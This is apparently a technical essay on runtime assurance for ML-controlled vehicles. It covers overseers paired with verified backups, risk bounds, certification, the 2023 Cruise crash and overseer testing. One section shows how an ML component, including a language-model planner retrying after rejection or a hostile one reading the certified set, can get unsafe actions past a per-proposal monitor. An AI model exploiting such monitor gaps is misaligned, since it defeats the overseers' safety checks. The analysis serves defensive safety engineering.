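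The premise about verification effort is the least certain of the four. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protective parts must meet the assurance level that the ML component's function would have required. If steering needs the highest level, so do the backup, overseer and switch. Any reduction in effort must therefore come from their simplicity. Hobbs and colleagues expect these parts to be generally easier to verify, because engineers can ignore performance. They add that verifying them does not take more work when the ML component becomes more complex.

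Reusing an old design as the backup can reduce testing even further. Sha describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747. Those laws had been in use for more than 25 years, so engineers already understood them well. For a taxiing aircraft, the equivalent is to use brakes that are already certified.

However, engineers must protect the aircraft everywhere the ML component operates. At each operating point, Nagarajan and colleagues require both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If no existing monitor or recovery function works at some point, the developer must build one that does or prohibit the aircraft from operating there. For example, a backup that can only brake can protect the aircraft while it taxis, but not just after take-off.

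When Tanya Crenshaw, a student of Sha's, reviewed the subject, there was little evidence on the overall cost, and researchers had analysed costs only through experiments on individual prototypes. She wrote in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) that the balance of costs and benefits was difficult to predict "except empirically".

### What the safety guarantee leaves out

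If the first three premises hold, a test team can leave the network out of its safety tests, but it still has to test the network for everything else. Suppose the taxiing network is replaced with a program that steers at random. The aircraft wanders towards the edge, the overseer detects this and the brakes stop it. The paired system has kept its safety guarantee, but the aircraft never reaches the runway.

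The guarantee also covers only hazards that the overseer can observe. Crenshaw gives the example of an early Simplex prototype that balanced a pendulum on a moving cart. It could recover from a bad controller, but it couldn't have kept the pendulum up if a faulty sensor had given the wrong angle. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards nobody thought of, either. An overseer that checks an aircraft's distance from the edge of the runway won't respond to a vehicle parked on the centreline.

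If unnecessary stops count as a safety problem, as they did for Cofer's team, the random program is unsafe too. Testers then have to measure how often the network causes a stop before they can call the system safe.

Even supporters do not ignore the ML component. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in safety, not to replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. This is sensible if one of the premises might be false, because a network that rarely needs the backup will expose a flaw in it less often.

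### The theorem on replacing the ML component

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out exactly what an overseer must do for the guarantee to hold with any ML component. Before each decision, their overseer calculates a set of actions that it certifies as safe, meaning that each action breaks no safety limit and leaves the backup able to take over afterwards. The vehicle carries out the ML component's proposed action if it is in the set, and otherwise the backup takes over.

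For an aircraft near the left edge of a runway, the certified set might be every steering angle from straight ahead to ten degrees right. The overseer makes an error if the set contains any unsafe angle, even one the network never proposes.

Let $\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the probability of such an error at decision $t$. Let $\eta$ be the residual risk of the design-time proof, which is the probability that the proof's assumptions about the vehicle and the backup turn out not to hold. Over $T$ decisions,

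$$P(\text{safety violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + \eta$$

The right-hand side contains nothing about the ML component, so the bound stays the same if a developer retrains the component, replaces it, or loses control of it to an attacker halfway through a run. But the values of $\alpha_t$ and $\eta$ must hold for every possible ML component, which is a demanding condition.

Suppose the design-time proof holds and the overseer makes no errors during the run. At each decision, either the vehicle carries out a safe action from the certified set, or the backup takes over from a state that the design-time proof covers, so no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires an overseer error at some decision or a failure of the design-time proof. The probability that at least one of these events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives the bound. The argument does not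 depend on how the ML component chooses its proposals.

Wan and colleagues also show that certifying the whole set correctly is the only way to limit unsafe proposals from every possible ML component. They imagine one that knows the true state of the vehicle and can read the certified set. Whenever the set contains an unsafe action, this component proposes it. The probability that an unsafe proposal gets through is then exactly the probability of an error in the set. (Not every such proposal would cause an accident, because an action counts as unsafe here whenever nobody has shown it to be safe. So a vehicle could avoid accidents even with a less careful overseer.)

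### Repeated proposals

Many overseers check each proposal as it arrives rather than certifying a set. These checks may use a second learned model or a few random simulations, and they are allowed a small error rate. Wan and colleagues show that this rate can be very misleading.

Suppose an overseer wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals. An ML component makes ten proposals in turn, all unsafe, and the vehicle carries out the first one that the overseer accepts. If the overseer's errors are independent, the probability that it rejects all ten is

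$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The probability that at least one unsafe proposal gets through is therefore 0.40, and with 50 proposals it is 0.92. This can happen even if the ML component isn't hostile, because trying again after a rejection is a normal way to run a language model that plans actions.

The risk depends on how the overseer's errors are related. It stays at 5% if the overseer makes the same mistake on all ten proposals or on none, and rises to 50% if its mistakes never coincide. A developer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell where in this range the risk lies.

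The remedy is to measure the probability that the certified set contains any unsafe action. If that probability is 5%, the risk at that decision is at most 5%, however many proposals the ML component makes. The problem doesn't arise within a single control cycle of the taxiing system, because the network produces only one estimate per cycle. It would arise for a planner that generated 50 routes and submitted them one after another.

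### How small the risk per decision must be

An overseer that makes ten decisions a second makes 360,000 in ten hours. If its total risk over those ten hours must stay below 10⁻⁴, the average risk per decision must be below about 3×10⁻¹⁰.

To show statistically that the overseer meets a risk target of 10⁻⁴ over ten hours, a test team would need nearly 11 billion decisions without an error at 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that takes 300,000 hours. The target is equivalent to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a stand-alone system would also need 300,000 failure-free hours to show that it meets the same target. So if the team establishes the overseer's reliability with the same kind of test, pairing saves no test hours unless the team can run the overseer faster than real time or run many copies of it at once.

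Adding up the risks can also exaggerate the danger. If a drifting position estimate makes the overseer wrong for a full minute, the sum includes 600 errors, even though they share one cause and could lead to at most one accident.

Wan and colleagues reply that the checking itself need not involve chance. In their preferred design, the overseer first estimates a range of states that the vehicle could be in. It then uses a fixed calculation to certify only those actions that are safe in every state in the range. If its sensors place a taxiing aircraft one metre left of the centreline, give or take 0.3 metres, every certified steering angle must be safe at 0.7 metres, at 1.3 metres and everywhere in between. The calculation adds no statistical risk, and the bound becomes

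$$P(\text{safety violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta$$

where $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is outside the estimated range at any time during the run. A minute of drift now counts once. In the classic Simplex architecture the overseer knows the state exactly, so $\Gamma$ is zero and only the risk of the design-time proof remains.

The test team then has to show that $\Gamma$ is small, which is still hard. The range must be right for all the vehicle's measurements at once. If each of 13 measurements has a 95% chance of lying within its own range, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 13 do is 51%. The range must also be right wherever the ML component takes the vehicle, and Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating it on one controller's normal behaviour does not guarantee this. They also prove that no overseer can be both reliable and useful when its sensors can't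 distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one.

The fixed calculation is also software and can contain bugs. A bug would violate the theorem's assumption, but the theorem's sum of risks would not include it. Engineers therefore have to verify the calculation by other means, such as the proofs that Cofer's team produced for its monitor selector and contingency manager.

### Retesting after an update

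The theorem matters most to developers who update their ML component often. If a developer retrains a stand-alone network every quarter and needs 30,000 failure-free hours each time, testing takes 120,000 hours a year. If a paired system meets the theorem's conditions, its safety argument stays valid after each update. Wan and colleagues conclude that developers can retrain or replace the ML component without a new safety argument, provided they don't change the state estimate, the checking calculation or the backup. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes.

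In practice, an update to the network may also affect the overseer. A new network might come with a new camera, and if one of the overseer's monitors uses the same camera, the state estimate changes too. A larger network on a shared computer could delay the overseer. Before relying on the old argument, the developer has to show that neither has happened.

The backup can also become less safe without any change to its own design if the vehicle needs it more often. Suppose the brakes fail to stop an aircraft in one activation out of 10,000. If the old network triggers them once every 100 hours, the failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the new network triggers them every hour, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The theorem accounts for this by requiring $\eta$ to cover even an ML component that triggers the backup constantly. But a developer who measured the backup's risk with one particular network has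 not met that requirement, and would at least have to measure how often the new network triggers the brakes.

Mission performance needs new tests after every update. The Department of Defense's guidebook rightly tells test teams to characterise the ML model even in a paired system. But these tests can be much shorter because the requirements are less extreme. To show that fewer than one taxi run in 1,000 ends in a needless stop, a developer needs about 3,000 runs with no such stop.

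### How far certifiers accept the argument

The idea has precedents in nuclear power and aviation. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites Canadian nuclear regulation, which requires a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. Similar rules are common in other countries. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest software level, that takes its steering commands from a guidance system too complex to certify above Level C. The flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A.

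Neither precedent involves machine learning. The main document for unmanned aircraft that use machine learning is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the published edition of F3269. ASTM published the first edition in 2017, after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) showed interest. NASA slides summarize the FAA's reaction to the research behind that edition as "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

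The 2021 edition supports changes to the ML component during and after initial certification, and lists lower costs and shorter schedules among the resulting benefits. But ASTM says only that this will "minimize" later changes to the approval, not that developers can upgrade without consulting the regulator. The standard also does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

An industry standard doesn't bind a regulator. In 2020 Cofer said the goal was a standard good enough that the FAA would accept monitors built to it as sufficient, which suggests that the FAA had not yet agreed. A year later ASTM noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components.

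In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed attempt to match the argument to existing rules. They studied the US military's airworthiness criteria, which were written for controllers that engineers can verify directly. Their design uses an overseer that makes small corrections to a neural network's commands instead of switching to a backup. They looked for criteria that the network could not easily meet by the usual methods, and tried to meet those criteria with an argument about the overseer.

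Rowanhill and colleagues found two such requirements in the two parts of the criteria they examined. One calls for a plan to verify all of the system's functions, and they judged that the argument could meet it fully. The other requires evidence that software does not contribute to hazards. The argument only partly met this requirement, because it covers only the hazards that the overseer's safety limits prevent. They ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the criteria, including those on control behaviour.

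Meeting the two requirements took 51 pieces of evidence. The largest group was proofs and other mathematical analysis, and much of the rest came from simulations, reviews and checks of the models. Only a small part was ordinary testing. So this study supports the claim that pairing can replace tests that nobody could finish, but it requires a large amount of analysis instead. The study is also a proposal from researchers, and it does not report that any certifying authority has approved an aircraft on this basis.

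Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the FAA also places learned components behind an independently designed monitor. They build such systems themselves, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They acknowledge that the documents range from concept papers and roadmaps to a standard still in development, and do not form a single certification regime.

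That unfinished standard is a joint project of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development, and Grosvenor and colleagues described it the same way in November.

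The standard's title refers to the development and assurance of systems that use machine learning, so the standard is unlikely to treat the ML component as a black box. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the current guidance calls for a documented development process for the learned component as well as an independent check on its actions. A developer who retrains a network might then have to submit new evidence about the training, even if the safety argument for the overseer and backup has not changed. Such evidence might also help developers, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, because regulators could give partial credit for assurance work on the ML component and might then require less of the other parts.

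## What a verified backup has been shown to do, and what must still be tested

The case for pairing a machine-learning system with a backup depends on engineers having verified the backup. Their proof holds only under stated assumptions, and most of the remaining testing concerns those assumptions.

### What "verified safe" means

A claim that a backup is verified safe needs a property that must stay true, a set of states in which the backup may take over, and a model that predicts how the machine will move. A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position, speed and heading. Let $A$ be the set of states that break no safety limit. The backup is verified safe if engineers have shown that

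$$\phi(t;x,w)\in A \quad \text{for all } x\in R,\; w\in W,\; t\ge 0$$

Here $R$ is the set of states in which the backup may take over, and $W$ is the set of disturbances included in the model, such as gusts of wind. The term $\phi(t;x,w)$ is the state the model predicts $t$ seconds after the backup takes over in state $x$, with disturbances $w$.

For the taxiing aircraft, the property might be that the wheels stay on the runway. The starting states might be those with a speed of at most 5 metres per second, a heading within 10 degrees of the centreline and a distance of at least 2.2 metres to the edge. In the model, the brakes might reduce the speed by 1 metre per second each second. A proof for these starting states doesn't cover an aircraft that starts at 6 metres per second.

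### Finding the recoverable region

The recoverable region is the largest set $R$ for which the claim is true. A vehicle that starts inside the region stays inside for as long as the backup is in control, a property Hobbs and colleagues call forward invariance. The region depends on the backup. A car whose backup can brake and swerve can recover from more states than one whose backup can only brake. No backup's region can extend beyond the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which at least one controller could keep the vehicle safe.

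In simple cases engineers can work out the region exactly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft approaching an object, with thrusters that can change its speed by at most one unit per second each second. At closing speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so at distance $d$ it can recover if

$$v \le \sqrt{2d}$$

At a distance of 50 units, the highest safe speed is 10 units per second.

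Most machines are too complicated for this, so engineers settle for a smaller region that they can justify. They may calculate it in advance by finding a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary, and proving that the backup never lets $h$ fall below zero. The overseer then only has to calculate $h$ for the current state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such methods don't generally scale to machines with many state variables, and that the resulting region may be much smaller than the true one. An underestimate is safe, but it makes the overseer intervene unnecessarily.

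The overseer can also check the backup while the vehicle is moving. It simulates the backup from the current state for a limited time, and checks that the vehicle breaks no limit on the way and ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. That state could be standing still in a safe place for a car, or circling clear of obstacles for an aeroplane. This requires much less calculation in advance, but the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more sensitive the prediction is to noise and model errors.

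### A correct proof and a collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, when the overseer calls on the backup. The brakes take $\tau = 0.5$ seconds to act and then slow the car by $a = 6$ metres per second each second. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 + 33 = 43 \text{ metres}$$

An engineer proves this, and the developer sets the overseer to act 45 metres from any stationary obstacle. Then it rains. The wet road allows only 3 metres per second each second, and the car needs 77 metres. It travels 10 of its 45 metres before the brakes act, so it brakes over the remaining 35 and reaches the obstacle at

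$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2\times 3\times 35} \approx 14 \text{ metres per second}$$

That is about 50 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, and the overseer and the brakes did what their designers intended. The car was simply 32 metres outside its wet-road recoverable region when the backup took over. (It had little to spare on a dry road either, since a delay of 0.6 seconds would have been enough to cause a collision.)

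The developer could instead prove the claim for every road that allows braking of at least 3 metres per second each second. The overseer would then have to act at 77 metres, which is 34 metres earlier than a dry road requires. On ice that allowed only 1 metre per second each second, the car would need 210 metres, and no developer would want to use that distance everywhere. The overseer could instead estimate the grip, or the developer could forbid the car to drive on ice. Both options are reasonable, but somebody then has to test the estimate or check that the car recognises ice.

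### The tests that remain

The example shows that the test team has to check the model against real roads, which it could do by braking from 20 metres per second with worn tyres and full loads, in weather and on surfaces that represent actual use. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 takes more than 77 metres, the team needs about 3,000 stops with none longer than that. At two minutes a stop, including the drive back to the start, this takes 100 hours. The same hours spent driving a stand-alone network would show only that it fails less than about three times in 100 hours. The backup therefore saves testing time, provided the brakes are simple enough that a few conditions, such as speed, load and grip, account for nearly all of the variation in stopping distance.

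The team also has to find out which states the backup will start from in practice. They are unlikely to be typical, because the overseer switches to the backup when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the network steers the car into a bend so tight that cornering uses 80% of the tyres' grip. Only 60% is left for braking at first, because the sideways and backward forces combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. If the car holds the bend as it slows, it needs about 49 metres to stop on a dry road instead of 43. The overseer that acts at 45 metres would again be too late, and straight-line braking tests would not reveal this.

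Sometimes a backup must not start at all. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the automatic system that rescued the F-16 pilot must not begin its recovery manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when its nose is too high relative to the airflow. These exclusions make sense, but the backup offers no protection while they apply. A test team would want to know how often the aircraft is in those states and whether anything else protects it there.

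The backup also has to last until the danger has passed. A parked car can stay parked, although it may become a hazard if a hundred others have stopped on the same streets. An aeroplane that circles while it waits for help will run out of fuel. In one of their spacecraft examples, Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in the state and require that it never runs out. They then choose orbits around the other spacecraft that need no thrust. If a backup can't continue indefinitely, the test team has to compare how long it can last with how long help takes to arrive, and the slowest arrivals matter more than the average.

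Finally, the backup has to work after long disuse. Brakes seize, batteries age and maps go out of date, even though the proof stays the same. Suppose hidden faults appear at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour and each stays until the next inspection. If inspections are $T$ hours apart, the fraction of time the backup is broken is about $\lambda T/2$. For one fault per 100,000 hours, that is about 4% with yearly inspections and about 0.01% with daily ones. A better ML component makes these faults harder to notice, because the backup is needed less often. Using the vehicle's ordinary brakes for the backup helps, because every normal stop partly tests it.

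### Verifying the backup in advance or checking each plan

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought about how much verification a backup needs. One requires extensive verification of the backup and the overseer before the vehicle enters service. The other assumes nothing about the backup and has the overseer check the backup's plans while the vehicle is moving. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers can obtain formal guarantees either way.

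Verifying in advance suits a backup that only has to stop a slow aircraft. It is much harder for a group of fast aircraft converging on one point, because they can't stop and each one's escape route depends on the others. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, propose a way to use an unverified backup in such cases, even one that is a neural network. At each decision, their system works as follows:

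1. The ML component proposes a single command.
2. The backup adds further commands to make a complete plan, which starts with the proposal and is meant to end in safety.
3. The overseer simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if the vehicle breaks no limit and can stay safe indefinitely afterwards.
4. If the overseer accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one, and the vehicle carries out the first command.
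5. If the overseer rejects the plan, or can't finish the check in time, the vehicle carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

The braking car illustrates this if we ignore the delay before the brakes act. The car moves at 20 metres per second and makes a decision every half second, or every 10 metres. It needs 33 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the obstacle, the ML component proposes to keep going, and the backup adds braking from the next decision onward. The car would stop 17 metres short of the obstacle, so the overseer accepts the plan. At 50 metres, the same plan would leave 7 metres, so the overseer accepts it again. At 40 metres, it would end in a collision, so the overseer rejects it. The car instead follows the stored plan accepted at 50 metres, whose next command is to brake, and stops 7 metres short.

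Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the ML component and the backup do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the overseer never accepts an unsafe one. At every decision, the vehicle either continues its current safe plan or switches to another, so it always has one to follow. This theorem would hold even if the overseer rejected every plan, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the ML component never loses control. Each of the ML component's commands must leave at least one safe plan available, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the overseer must accept every safe plan.

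In a simulation, seven robots started on a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side. At the eleventh step, the backup produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The overseer rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a harder run with 12 robots, the overseer rejected plans ten times, and every robot still arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

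The other study used a detailed model of the F-16, with 16 state variables per aircraft. A simple autopilot stood in for the ML component and flew every aircraft straight across a circle, towards a collision in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed to handle two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared the networks alone with the same networks under an overseer that required 1,500 feet of separation. A separation of less than 500 feet counts as a near collision.

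| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but pushed them much further off course than necessary. With the overseer, the aircraft could fly closer to their direct routes. When there were 15 aircraft, they moved in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

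These results show that an unreliable backup can be part of a safe system if the overseer can predict the outcome of every plan. But there is then much more to verify in the overseer. It has to simulate up to 240 state variables correctly and decide whether the final state will stay safe, rather than just check whether the current state is inside a known region. For the aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues used a geometric rule that required the wings to be nearly level and every pair of aircraft to have been moving apart for several seconds. That rules out later collisions between those aircraft if they all keep flying straight, but not collisions with a mountain or an aircraft outside the group.

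The simulation also needs testing. Two F-16s that approach head-on at the study's speed of 807 feet per second get 1,614 feet closer each second. An overseer that checked their simulated positions only once a second could miss the whole 0.6 seconds when they were within 500 feet of each other.

Speed matters less for safety, because a late check only makes the vehicle fall back on its stored plan, but it does affect performance. The study's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If a plan had to cover 60 seconds, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system made a decision every two seconds. Running the simulations in parallel would take just over a second.

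Black-Box Simplex also still needs an accurate model. If the braking car's overseer uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, it will store plans that can't work, and the car will hit the obstacle at nearly 13 metres per second. Mehmood and colleagues correctly say that traditional methods need an accurate model as well, so Black-Box Simplex doesn't save the test team those 3,000 stops. They did show that an overseer can allow for some uncertainty. For the seven robots, calculating every position that could result from small sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds.

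Allowing for uncertainty, however, means rejecting more plans. In that test, each robot's position could be off by up to 0.1 units and its velocity by up to 0.1 units per second, so after a three-second plan two robots could be 0.8 units closer together than predicted. To guarantee a separation of 1.7 units, the overseer would have to require about 2.5 in the simulation, and it would have rejected the plans that brought the 12 robots within 1.724 units of each other.

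Black-Box Simplex helps with disuse because its backup makes a new plan at every decision. If the backup stops working, the overseer will immediately start rejecting plans. The brakes, or whatever else carries out the plan, still need inspections.

If a vehicle can stop, I expect advance verification to take less effort, because a short calculation and a few thousand test stops cover most of what matters.

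 Black-Box Simplex makes more sense where no simple manoeuvre is safe and the developer can afford to verify a simulator.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began a fallback manoeuvre in San Francisco with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. A report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator includes a reconstruction of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. A human driver in the next lane had struck a woman crossing the road and thrown her in front of the taxi. The taxi braked a quarter of a second before it hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, which was its fallback manoeuvre, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

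Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software chose its response to a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The collision detection software was therefore acting as an overseer with two backups to choose from. Whether or not Cruise had formally verified the pull-over, the manoeuvre started from a state in which it could not be safe.

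Exponent traced the choice to pull over to the pedestrian's position. The software located the impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so low and close that the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one, and began a pull-over manoeuvre instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre should have ended there, but the taxi moved because its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

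Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. Each part might well have passed a test against its specification. The car finally stopped because the software treated a difference in its wheel speeds as a malfunction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. He also points out that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the goal of such a manoeuvre, means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee minimal risk.

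Ordinary road testing would have been a poor way to find the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Cruise had driven a little over five million, so its chance of seeing one was 5% to 39%.

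A list of imagined accidents might not have included this one either. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a collision. But testers could have asked what would make the pull-over dangerous without having to imagine the other car, and a person under the car is an obvious answer. They could then have driven a car into a soft dummy lying in the road and checked whether the car stayed still afterwards. Testing twelve dummy positions and four points of impact, with both a correct and an incorrect map, would take 96 runs.

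An accurate map can hide a software error during testing. On a test track with such a map, a car in the outermost lane would have recorded a side impact, and its software would have determined that the car was already in an acceptable place and kept it there. The test would have passed even though the software had misjudged the collision. To catch the error, testers would have had to use other lanes, put errors in the map or check the recorded point of impact as well as the car's movement.

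After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records and ran extensive simulations of similar situations, which took about three weeks. So once the company knew what to look for, it could investigate the problem without driving millions of miles. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the collision detection. Cruise says a car with the update would have stayed still.

Koopman recommends a more cautious backup, which would wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. In this case the staff connected within about five seconds, while the taxi was still pulling over. He suspects that Cruise preferred to move quickly because its cars had been heavily criticised for blocking traffic. Staying still can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, but waiting a few seconds would rarely add much risk. The designers of the F-16's rescue system faced a similar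 choice and ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions. Under that rule, the taxi would not be allowed to pull over until something had confirmed that nobody was underneath. One of its cameras could have helped with this check, because it showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

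## Testing the overseer for missed, late and false interventions

In the Cruise crash, the overseer misjudged the impact. An overseer can fail by doing nothing while the ML component causes a safety violation (a missed intervention), or by acting after the vehicle has left the recoverable region (a late intervention), which may be no better than not acting. It can also hand control to the backup unnecessarily (a false intervention). An overseer that kept the vehicle parked would have no missed interventions, so a low rate of them says little about the overseer's quality unless the test team also measures false interventions with the same settings.

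### What the overseer checks

The simplest overseers compare the vehicle's physical state with a boundary, as Cofer's taxiing monitors do. The overseer in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) does the same for an autonomous aircraft joining a piloted one in formation, and it intervenes to prevent a collision or keep the autonomous aircraft inside its permitted airspace. A test has to measure how far the estimated state is from the true one, and how much room the vehicle has left when the overseer acts. For the taxiing aircraft drifting at 0.87 metres per second, a half-second delay uses up more than 40 centimetres of that room.

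The test cases for such an overseer are vehicle states, mostly near the boundary, and the team can choose them without knowing anything about the network. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, each simulated run lasted 30 seconds and started from a chosen position, heading and time of day. A team could test an overseer the same way, by starting the aircraft at various distances from the edge.

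Other overseers check the ML component's output. One might reject a position estimate that jumps two metres between consecutive images, or one that the network gives with low confidence. The test has to measure how many wrong outputs the overseer rejects and how many correct ones it accepts, so the team needs to know the correct answer in every case. The team also needs many inputs that this particular network gets wrong, which are hard to find if the network is good. *TRIM* (2026), on networks that detect objects in laser scans, points out that a network that misses an object may produce no output for it. The overseer then has no low confidence score to detect. The test cases must therefore include missed objects as well as wrongly labelled ones.

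A third kind of overseer judges whether the input is unfamiliar, for example by comparing an image's brightness with that of the training images. The team can create test cases by altering ordinary images or by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data. The team can easily measure how many of these the overseer flags, but it also has to check whether the network is wrong on the flagged images and right on the others.

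Some overseers check the network's internal activity instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an estimate when that activity lacks the features the network normally relies on, which can happen even when the image looks normal and the output is confident. This overseer needs the same tests as one that checks outputs, because it is also meant to catch wrong answers.

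Any overseer can be too slow, especially one that uses a large model. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) timed several overseers for a self-driving model on 100 cases and compared the results with the model's rate of ten plans a second, which leaves a tenth of a second for each check. For the language-model overseers, the timing left out preparing the evidence and the prompt, so the full delay would be longer. A test for lateness should start the clock when the sensor reading arrives and stop it when the brakes begin to act.

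### False interventions per hour

An overseer that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in 10,000 wrongly triggers the backup, the number of false interventions per hour is

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 3.6$$

An overseer that checks ten times a second and is right 99.99% of the time would stop the aircraft needlessly about every 17 minutes. If the network puts the aircraft in danger once every 1,000 hours, there would be 3,600 false interventions for each necessary one. To reduce false interventions to one every 1,000 hours, the overseer would have to be wrong in no more than one check in 36 million.

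An error rate per check can therefore make the overseer look far more reliable than it is. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids this by defining the false-alarm risk as the chance of at least one alarm in a safe sequence. This definition suits a taxi run equally well. A three-minute run has 1,800 checks, so with one false alarm per 10,000 checks, about 16% of safe runs would include a needless stop.

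That figure applies if the errors are independent. If they came in clusters of 20, for example during two seconds of glare, the same error rate would cause only one false intervention every five or six hours.

Clustering also weakens an obvious remedy, which is to intervene only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce false interventions to about one in 2,800 hours and delay real ones by only a tenth of a second. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so an error on one is likely to recur on the next. The test team has to measure the rule's benefit on continuous recordings, because a shuffled collection of single images would exaggerate it.

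### The taxiing experiments

Cofer's team needed dangerous situations to test its overseer, and a well-trained network would have produced few. The team therefore trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The overseer intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In another demonstration, the team ran a network trained only on afternoon images at noon, and the overseer commanded the aircraft to slow down or halt because of where it was heading.

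Cofer gives no rates of missed or false interventions, so these demonstrations show that the overseer can work, but not how often it does. The same method could measure those rates, though. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than one danger in 1,000, a team needs to test it on about 3,000 dangers with no misses. A network that causes one danger every 1,000 hours would take 3 million hours to produce that many, while one that causes a danger in every three-minute run would take 150 hours.

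A bad network is a reasonable substitute for the real one in tests for missed and late interventions if the overseer checks only the aircraft's position, provided the bad network steers the aircraft off the line at similar speeds and angles. It works poorly if the overseer checks inputs or outputs, because two networks make mistakes on different images. Retraining the real network causes the same problem, since it changes which images the network gets wrong. To test for false interventions, the team needs to run the real network in ordinary use.

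Cofer's design also checks for unfamiliar images, to help decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT rather than to stop the aircraft. An error in this check could return control to the network too early, which a test that looked only for missed stops would overlook.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used simulation to set the overseer's rules in the first place. They worked on the taxiing problem at NASA with two different networks. Their program simulated taxi runs of about three minutes, one at a time, and chose each new run to reveal as much as possible about where the system performed well.

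For example, one network performed better overall but failed when dirt on the camera lens covered certain parts of the image, while the other performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The overseer therefore switches to the less sensitive network when dirt appears in those places, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is good enough.

Another rule switches networks only after the image has been blurred for ten seconds, to avoid rapid changes back and forth. A drifting aircraft could move nearly nine metres sideways in that time, so the delay would be far too long for an emergency stop, though it suits a choice between two adequate networks.

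He and Schumann don't report how often the finished overseer was wrong. To find out, a test team would need new runs, because an overseer will look better than it is on the runs engineers used to set its rules. The team would also have to test the software that detects the dirt.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

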